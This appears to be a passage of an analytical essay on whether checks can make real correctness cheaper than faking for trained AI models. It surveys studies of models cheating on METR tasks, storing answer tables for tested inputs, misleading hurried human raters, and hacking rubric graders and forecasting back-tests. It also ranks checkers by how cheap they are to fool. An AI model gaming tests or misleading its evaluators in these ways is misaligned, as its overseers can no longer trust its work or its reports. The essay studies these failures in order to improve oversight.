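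| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. When it excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks, because every recorded attempt at them involved cheating. That fits the evidence that models fake more as honest work gets harder, but METR didn't vary the difficulty of a task, and it notes that the wording of instructions also affects cheating. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

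### What a project's maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into its code, can notice faults that the tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches from five models without knowing who had written them. After adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

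The maintainers rejected some of these patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If the task is to fix a bug, a fix rejected only for its style is still correct. If the task is to write a change the project would accept, about half of the test-passing patches were accepted errors, which gives a faking ratio of about one. The models also had only one attempt each, while human contributors can revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

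Maintainers reject good work too. METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68%, though on average they rated the patches 90% of the way to acceptance. Their standards may have changed since, and some of the decisions were a matter of taste. A model trained on such decisions would lose reward on much of its correct work, as it does when tests are too strict.

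Experts also have to spend time reviewing every answer, whereas a test suite can be reused. Rajan cites a repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which engineers fixed or removed 480 tasks in 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task. Even at ten minutes per patch, a maintainer would need over 8,500 hours to review as many answers as Bottman and Oblomkov's models produced in 100 training steps.

### Ranking the checkers by faking cost

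The ranking below starts with the checker that is hardest to fool. It assumes that the intended task is to prove a particular theorem or fix a particular problem, and that the model knows how the checker works.

| Checker | Cheapest likely fake |
|---|---|
| Formal proof of a theorem that experts have reviewed | an exploit in the software around the kernel |
| Review by a maintainer, after hidden tests | readable code with a fault that neither catches |
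| Hidden tests in a sealed environment | a partial fix that fails only on untested inputs |
| Visible tests | stored answers to the tested inputs |

Visible tests rank last because the model can work directly from their expected answers. When Sonnet 5.5 attacked a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, one of its fakes was a table of the 16 tested queries. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the attacks succeeded only when the model had read the tests. Hidden tests lose their advantage if the environment leaks them. In Thaman's experiments, moving the grader's files out of the model's reach was among the changes that reduced shortcuts.

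The ranking of human review above hidden tests is less certain. Review ranks higher here because the maintainers rejected about half of the patches that hidden tests had accepted. In a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, they approved a patch for only one of 27 problems. Human review without any tests might rank lower, because a subtle bug can be easy to trigger but hard to see. Also, nobody had trained these models on maintainers' verdicts, and a model that had learned what reviewers overlook might fool them more often than it fools a good set of hidden tests.

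Formal proof ranks first only if somebody can write down exactly what is wanted. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applies machine-checked proofs to the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, stating what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. This failed on 22 tasks with every proof system tried, because the fix didn't change anything that such statements can describe. They would miss a patch that only makes a program faster, for example. The method also needs a known correct patch to start from, so for a new bug somebody would first have to work out the specification, as Wentworth warned about outsourced software.

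## How much cheaper plausibility is in advice and long essays

An essay about whether a town should close one of its two hospitals has to be checked claim by claim, because nobody can run tests on it or state its conclusion as a theorem. It might make 40 factual claims, such as how many patients each hospital treated last year and how long an ambulance takes to cross the town. To check one, the reader has to find the source, read it and decide whether it supports the claim. At 90 minutes a claim, checking all 40 takes 60 hours, which matches the guess in the first section's table.

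A false claim takes no longer to write than a true one, and the writer skips the work of finding out what is true. An invented ambulance time looks the same on the page as a real one. Hurried readers judge an essay by how it looks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

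### Checking five claims out of forty

A reader can save time by checking a few claims at random. Suppose 8 of the 40 claims are false and she checks 5, which takes her seven and a half hours. The chance that all five are true is 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 × 28/36, or 31%, so she finds at least one false claim 69% of the time. If only 2 of the 40 are false, she finds at least one 24% of the time.

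| False claims among 40 | Chance that 5 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 12 |
| 2 | 24% | 31 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 38 |

One false claim can reverse the conclusion if the whole argument depends on it, as with the ambulance time. The reader does better if she checks the most important claims first, but she has to be able to tell which those are and recognise a false one when she checks it.

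A writer can make false claims harder to find by adding true ones. If he pads the essay with 40 true but trivial facts, 8 of its 80 claims are false, and checking five at random finds a false one 42% of the time instead of 69%. He can also mislead by omission. If he leaves out that only one of the hospitals has a maternity ward, checking the claims he does make won't reveal it.

Spot checks still favour careful work. A reader who rejects any essay in which she finds an error would pass 76% of essays with two false claims and 31% of those with eight. A model trained on her verdicts would get a higher average reward for more accurate essays, and penalties for failed checks could widen the difference. But checking 16 essays on one question would take her 120 hours, and in practice raters get minutes.

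### Three minutes for a long passage

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at winning approval. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The models were Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B.

The reading task was run with two different reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The code reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle. This imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

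People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had 3 minutes for each reading question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had 10 minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. A 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,800 words) takes about 15 minutes to read, so the reading evaluators could only search it for support.

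After training, the evaluators approved more answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions and from 29.6% to 47.9% on code. The trained reading model contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence. The trained coding model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, more answers were correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

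These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the evidence. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

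The criticism concerns the training, so it matters less for how the evaluators judged answers from the untrained models. They approved 41% to 47% of those models' wrong reading answers, depending on the set, and 30% of their wrong programs. The evaluators had two options to choose from, so their results on the reading questions were only a little better than guessing. More time seems to help a lot, since the answer key for the same questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

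A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar split between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On Marketplace, one of the paper's three sets of test questions, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and it paltered more, meaning that it misled people with statements that are literally true. These counts of misleading language don't show how many wrong answers the raters approved.

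Developers seldom publish data showing how well their raters distinguish correct answers from plausible ones. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which don't report in their methods how often raters agreed. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the raters were right, because hurried readers can all be misled by the same confident essay.

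### More claims, true or false

Research on persuasion shows more directly what convinces a reader who can't check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

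The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than a group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

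The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a listener had less than half a minute per claim, including the time to read and reply. When held to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

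Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Listeners hardly noticed inaccurate claims. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

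A persuader gains almost nothing by checking claims for listeners like these. A model that writes advisory essays for hurried raters is in a similar position. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary accuracy at random, and a group of conversations with more claims usually has more claims that are accurate, so it's hard to separate the effect of accurate claims from the effect of claims in general. They had also instructed the AI to persuade by supplying information. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so true claims can also take little effort to produce.

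The listeners were survey participants with little reason to check anything. Among those the researchers contacted again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would not help a developer who collects ratings right after people read an answer.

### Grading against a rubric

Developers can give a grader a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each, instead of asking for an overall impression. A rubric for the hospital essay might give 3 points for comparing ambulance times, 2 for giving both hospitals' running costs and 1 for making a clear recommendation. The grader, usually a language model, decides whether the essay meets each criterion. An essay that compares ambulance times and makes a clear recommendation but leaves out the running costs gets 4 of the 6 points, which is a reward of 0.67.

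Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. In each domain they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect the training.

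Before training, the researchers compared each grader with the panel's majority vote. The strong grader agreed on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were criteria it passed but the panel rejected, which made up about 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science.

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score did not keep up. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong grader, the two scores stayed close throughout.

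The researchers wanted to know how much of the model's learning was real. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had just started to pass and measured what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected. In the table, that share is given as a faking ratio, the number of genuine new passes for each wrong one.

| Grader and domain | New passes that the panel rejects | Faking ratio |
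|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 1.6, falling to 0.54 |
| Weak, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 0.59, falling to 0.33 |
| Strong, medicine | 15% to 21%, no trend | 3.8 to 5.7 |
| Strong, science | 19% to 28%, no trend | 2.6 to 4.3 |

With the weak grader, accepted errors soon became easier to produce than genuine improvements. The ratios are upper limits by the panel's standard, because a pass counts as wrong only if all three models reject it. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in medicine. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

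They also looked at 53,447 wrong passes to see what had fooled the graders. In 36% of them, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. For example, a grader might pass the hospital essay on "compares ambulance times and explains what they mean for stroke patients" when the essay only compares the times. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The strong grader made about a seventh as many wrong passes, in nearly the same proportions.

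The panel is made of language models, which may share blind spots with the graders. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel models and the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. They scored agreement with the experts from 0 to 100, giving passes and fails equal weight. Each panel model scored between 79 and 81. The strong grader scored 80 in both fields, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel was therefore no closer to the experts than the strong grader, although the researchers say human experts differ from one another by about as much.

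### What a rubric leaves out

A perfect grader would still apply an imperfect rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training under the strong grader. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without one.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric | Before training | After training |
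|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as "lists at least three symptoms". Only 8.6% went to criteria about what should be absent, such as false statements. People can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might go wrong. During training, the model met more of the criteria about presence (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those about absence (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

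Longer answers also contained more false claims. As training went on, answers that met more presence criteria made more false claims, but each claim was no more likely to be false than before. A spot check would hardly detect the increase. Checking five random claims finds an error 24% of the time in an essay with 2 false claims among 40, and 23% of the time in one with 6 among 120, although the longer essay contains three times as many false claims.

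The judges preferred the shorter answers partly because they were instructed to count false claims, mark down padding and score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. A patient might reasonably prefer the fuller answer, and no patients or doctors took part in this comparison. The researchers also say they haven't shown that the rubrics caused the decline, which they could test by changing the weights.

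Training with rubrics improved the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, none of which the model saw in training. The original model scored 0.214. With the weak grader, the score rose to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.316 by step 450. Even the weak grader, which had rewarded so many errors, therefore improved the model on the physicians' criteria. However, these rubrics also put about three quarters of their weight on presence, so some of the gain may come from longer answers. Judges without a rubric were closer to evenly split on the HealthBench questions, preferring the original model's answer on 407 of the 718 where both ways of judging produced a winner.

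Stronger grading reduced both problems. When judges rated the model overall without a rubric, its score in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The remaining decline with the strong grader came partly from its own errors and partly from gaps in what the rubric covered, and better grading would not fix those gaps.

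A developer who can't afford a panel can get some warning from the model being trained. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak grader, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept climbing almost to the end, so a developer could have stopped training when the likelihood peaked. The method measures how close the model has come to writing for the rubric, so it probably can't reveal what the rubric omits.

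The same experiment shows how much a leaked rubric would raise scores. Before any training, the panel scored the medical model at 0.25, and at 0.75 when the model could see the criteria. A grader's rubric therefore needs to be hidden as carefully as a test suite.

### Reviewers who know the answer

A research paper is a long essay whose claims rest on experiments, and some readers do have the time and knowledge to judge one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for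 experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete, typeset papers. The reviewers gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The agents had also relied on small data sets that they had hand-picked or generated. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

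This counts against the idea that a plausible long text will always pass review, since the papers had the form of research and it didn't help them. But the reviewers were unusually well prepared, because they had spent months on the same questions. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced the design.

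The experiment also doesn't show how well these experts would spot a fake, because the agents weren't trying to fool them. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments didn't support them. A model trained on reviewers' verdicts might learn to keep the attractive claims and describe the experiments more cleverly.

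AI reviewers caught many of the same faults at far less expense. Each agent could send drafts to a reviewing model, which accepted none in fifteen rounds. It was milder than the experts, though, and buried serious objections among minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews good enough to judge research could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. They also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

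Ordinary peer review takes less work than what these authors did, and is much less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent some submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can exploit this by submitting many generated papers and reporting only the successes. If a committee accepts one weak paper in ten, twenty weak submissions will produce two acceptances on average.

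Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each review took an expert days. That is far too slow for training, which needs a verdict on every answer.

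## Why a single forecast cannot be checked and many can

Given a few days, experts can tell a weak research paper from a good one, but they can't check a forecast before the event, however long they have. Suppose the essay on the town's hospitals gives a 70% chance that the remaining hospital will run out of beds within a year of the closure. The council has to vote before anyone knows, and since hurried readers like confident text, the writer may do better by claiming 95%.

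If one forecaster gives a 70% chance that the beds will run out and another gives 95%, the outcome does little to show which forecast was better. Both look right if the beds run out, and neither is refuted if they don't, because both allowed for that. People can check a forecaster's record over many events, though. About 70% of the events he gave a 70% chance should happen, a property forecasters call calibration.

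### Scoring a probability

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so he does best on average by stating the true chance, or his honest estimate of it. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the side he rated likelier won, lacks this property because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit.

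Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and forecasts are scored by squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and a forecast of 95% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. The honest forecast is better on average, but on any one question the overconfident forecast scores better 70% of the time, because when the event happens it scores 0.0025 and the honest forecast scores 0.09.

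The difference between their scores averages 0.0625, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across questions. About 54 independent questions are needed for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. For a forecaster whose probabilities are off by d, the number needed is 16q(1 − q)/d², where q is the true probability, so small errors take far more questions to detect.

| True chance | Forecast | Expected deficit | Chance of beating the honest forecaster on one question | Questions needed |
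|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 0.0625 | 70% | 54 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.01 | 70% | 336 |
| 70% | 75% | 0.0025 | 70% | 1,344 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | 99% | 1,584 |

The last row describes a forecaster who says that a rare disaster is impossible. The Brier score hardly penalises him. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what actually happened, gives him an infinite penalty if the disaster occurs. But the logarithmic score is sensitive to mistakes in recording outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that if a fixed share of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster can improve his logarithmic score by keeping his probabilities away from 0 and 1.

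### A judge, a price or an outcome

Developers who want to train a model to forecast can reward it in three ways.

| Training signal | When the verdict arrives | Main source of error | Cheapest likely fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's opinion of the reasoning | at once | the judge doesn't know the outcome | a fluent, confident rationale |
| A market or crowd price | at once | the traders' mistakes | copying the price |
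| The resolved outcome | after the event | luck | finding the answer in leaked information |

A judge can notice that a forecast ignores an obvious fact, but can't easily tell whether 70% or 95% is the better probability. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on live questions, argues against grading the process with a rubric because this adds a step between the reward and the goal.

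A market price is far less noisy than an outcome. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, the price of a "yes" share is roughly the crowd's probability. If the price and the true chance are both 70%, scoring a model by its forecast's squared distance from the price penalises a forecast of 95% on every question, so one question is as informative as 54 scored by outcome. But if the price is wrongly at 60%, the model learns to forecast 60%.

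It is also hard to tell whether a model is forecasting or copying the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, so it has an interest in how models compare with them. Paleka and colleagues propose scoring a model by how far it beats the crowd. A model that copied the price would score zero, so developers could show it the price without harm.

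The outcome of a forecast is noisy, but a model can't change it with a persuasive argument. Luck adds random error, which mostly just slows learning, provided that the model doesn't know the answer in advance and the training algorithm treats large and small mistakes differently.

### Training on resolved questions

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The model saw news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. With standard GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread, 39.3% of the model's forecasts ended up below 10% or above 90%. It gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, 7.9% of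 forecasts were that extreme.

If a group contains two answers, 70% and 95%, and the event's true chance is 70%, the Brier score gives the 95% answer a push (its score minus the group average) of +0.04 when the event happens and −0.21 when it doesn't. The average push is −0.03, so training favours the 70% answer. Dividing by the spread of the group's scores turns the pushes into +1 and −1, and the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 in favour of 95%. This removes the rare, heavy penalty that makes the Brier score proper, so training rewards whichever answer scores better most often.

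The researchers also tried ReMax, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread. They mixed in 100,000 automatically written questions and took the median of seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions, this system scored 0.190, against 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market price scored 0.151, so a model that copied it would have beaten them all. Most of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which developed the method for writing questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score improved by 27% after training.

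Such gains could come from practising the format rather than from learning from the outcomes. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) tested this by training some models on randomised outcomes. Models trained on the real outcomes were 7% to 10% more accurate than both those models and the untrained versions.

Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that bad reasoning gets the right answer about half the time. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore had models write questions with short free-form answers from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. Lucky guesses are much rarer on these questions, which makes faking harder. The model being tested gives an answer and a probability q, and scores 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong.

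This score is proper, but it trained the model to avoid guessing. If the model has a 10% chance of naming the right person and states that probability, its expected score is 0.01, only slightly more than the 0 it is certain to get by answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Chandak and colleagues then added a point for every correct name, which raises the expected score for guessing to 0.11. That point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still maximizes its expected score by stating its true probability. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose. When only correct names were rewarded, the model's stated probabilities earned a lower average score than answering 0% every time.

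The final 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120B on 302 held-out questions, although several larger models named the right answer more often.

### Answers that leak into back-tests

Waiting for events is slow, so most of this work uses back-tests. Researchers give a model only information from before some past date and ask about events that have happened since. If an answer leaks, the model can earn the reward without forecasting.

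The choice of questions can itself reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 she could not yet know that it was no. Similarly, a model asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could infer that she had not, since she would have reached that age only in 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers this way. In a third, made from news reports, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts.

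Search engines also leak later information, because pages change without changing their date and today's ranking reflects what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after the cut-off doesn't work reliably either, because models can't reliably judge whether their knowledge dates from before it, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

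Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions that survived their first checks contained the answer in the question or its background text. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the text. After the researchers removed these leaks, the same training made the model better. With all their filters on, training on 10,000 questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

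Training order can also leak answers, since a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question once, in date order, because on repeated passes it "learns the future". Paleka and colleagues object that date order only teaches a model to predict the near future. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so this leak may matter less than the others. Live questions avoid all of these problems, but they require waiting for the answers.

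### How models rank against people

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of bots and professional forecasters on live questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. The bots' score on each question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots averaged −20.03 against ten professionals, equivalent to giving 41% to an outcome that the professionals gave 50%. In spring 2026, Metaculus reports, the bots averaged −1.25 over 99 questions (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), equivalent to 49.4% against 50%. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so counting wins would have exaggerated the gap.

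Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that by summer the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in a seasonal Metaculus contest that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

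ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions drawn from prediction markets. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment objects to this extrapolation, and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are essential to their method. It also complains that many of the questions can be looked up in databases, but that doesn't apply to every comparison, because the professionals on Metaculus lost most of their lead on live questions about politics, business and many other subjects.

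Some published rankings rest on differences too small to mean much. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report that a small model they trained to search the web and forecast beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, scoring 0.254 against 0.256. Detecting a difference of 0.002 would take about 1,680 questions even in the simple case in the table above, where the true chance is 70%. If their score works like the one Turtel and colleagues used, a forecaster who always said 50% would have beaten both models.

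Forecasts on related questions provide less evidence of skill than the same number of forecasts on independent questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, where lower is better. Alaska was still undecided and provisionally counted for Mary Peltola. Based on the published probabilities, four races that Democrats won (Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas) account for about 0.012 of the 0.015 gap. The superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did in all four, so a good night for Democrats nationally could explain most of their lead.

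A forecaster who only wants to top a ranking can exploit questions that depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues point out that if many questions depend on one evenly balanced election, he can pick a winner, make every forecast fit that result, and look very accurate half the time. Repeating the test over separate periods exposes this strategy. Having models bet real money also helps detect copying, since a model that always agrees with the market price makes no profit.

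### Forecasts that stay cheap to fake

None of these tests work on vaguely worded forecasts. If the essay says that care in the town "may suffer", no outcome contradicts it. Chandak and colleagues rejected 60% of their machine-written questions, most often because the news article didn't settle the answer clearly. They also left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Metaculus had to annul 30 of its 327 spring questions.

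Conditional forecasts resolve only if the condition comes true. If the essay predicts ambulance times "if the town closes the hospital", and towns close hospitals in one such case out of ten, the worked example needs 540 questions instead of 54. The council also wants to know what the closure would cause. That requires comparing the town after the closure with the same town had it kept both hospitals, and nobody can observe both. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. That essay's sources expected gradual improvement but did not think models had caught up with the best human forecasters.

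Back-tests don't help much with distant forecasts, because testing a model on ten-year forecasts that have already resolved would require a model that knows nothing of the past ten years. Researchers can instead check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, for instance whether it rates an event at least as likely by 2028 as by 2027. Chandak and colleagues' training improved such consistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. A model could pass this test by inventing one coherent story about the future and deriving every probability from it, though nobody in that study trained a model to pass it.

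One-off events, such as the first closure of its kind, have no similar cases to supply the 54 questions. The only evidence is the forecaster's record on other questions, which helps if the skill carries over. A model can earn a good record on elections, prices and sports, then guess at a question about the town's hospitals in the same confident format, and the outcome of that one question would not show that it had guessed.

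## Whether better checking can make real correctness the cheaper route

Developers can improve the checks on an essay, a program or a proof, but nobody can check a ten-year forecast against its outcome until the ten years have passed. When an answer that only seems correct earns the same reward as a correct one, training reinforces whichever method passes the check more often. Better checking therefore helps only if it rejects a larger share of fakes than of correct answers.

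Optimists such as Leike expect AI systems to supply the extra checking. Pessimists reply that a model that has learned to fool one checker may learn to fool these too. Most tests of AI checkers have not involved training a model against them, so they don't show whether the pessimists are right.

### Models that point out flaws

A critic model reads an answer and lists what seems wrong with it. A reader of the essay on the town's hospitals needs 60 hours to check all 40 claims, but if a critic flags one that is false, she can find the error in 90 minutes by checking that claim alone.

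In his 2023 talk, Leike proposed measuring how much critics help by planting a flaw in a good answer, then comparing how often people find it with and without a critic. An audience member warned that a critic might notice signs of the editing instead of the error. In his team's earlier work on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read a model's critiques. OpenAI later trained a critic for code, and The Decoder's *CriticGPT* reports the company's finding that people using it gave better assessments in 60% of cases.

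In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the weakest caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because different models missed different errors, while running the same model three times added nothing. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. A critic may therefore be less likely to catch a writer who leaves out a relevant fact than one who invents a false one.

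GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, but it made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. At ten minutes per comment, a reader would need eight and a half hours per paper. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were right, and the original papers had flaws of their own. Litvak also used a language model to judge which comments matched the planted errors, and checked only a few of its judgments by hand.

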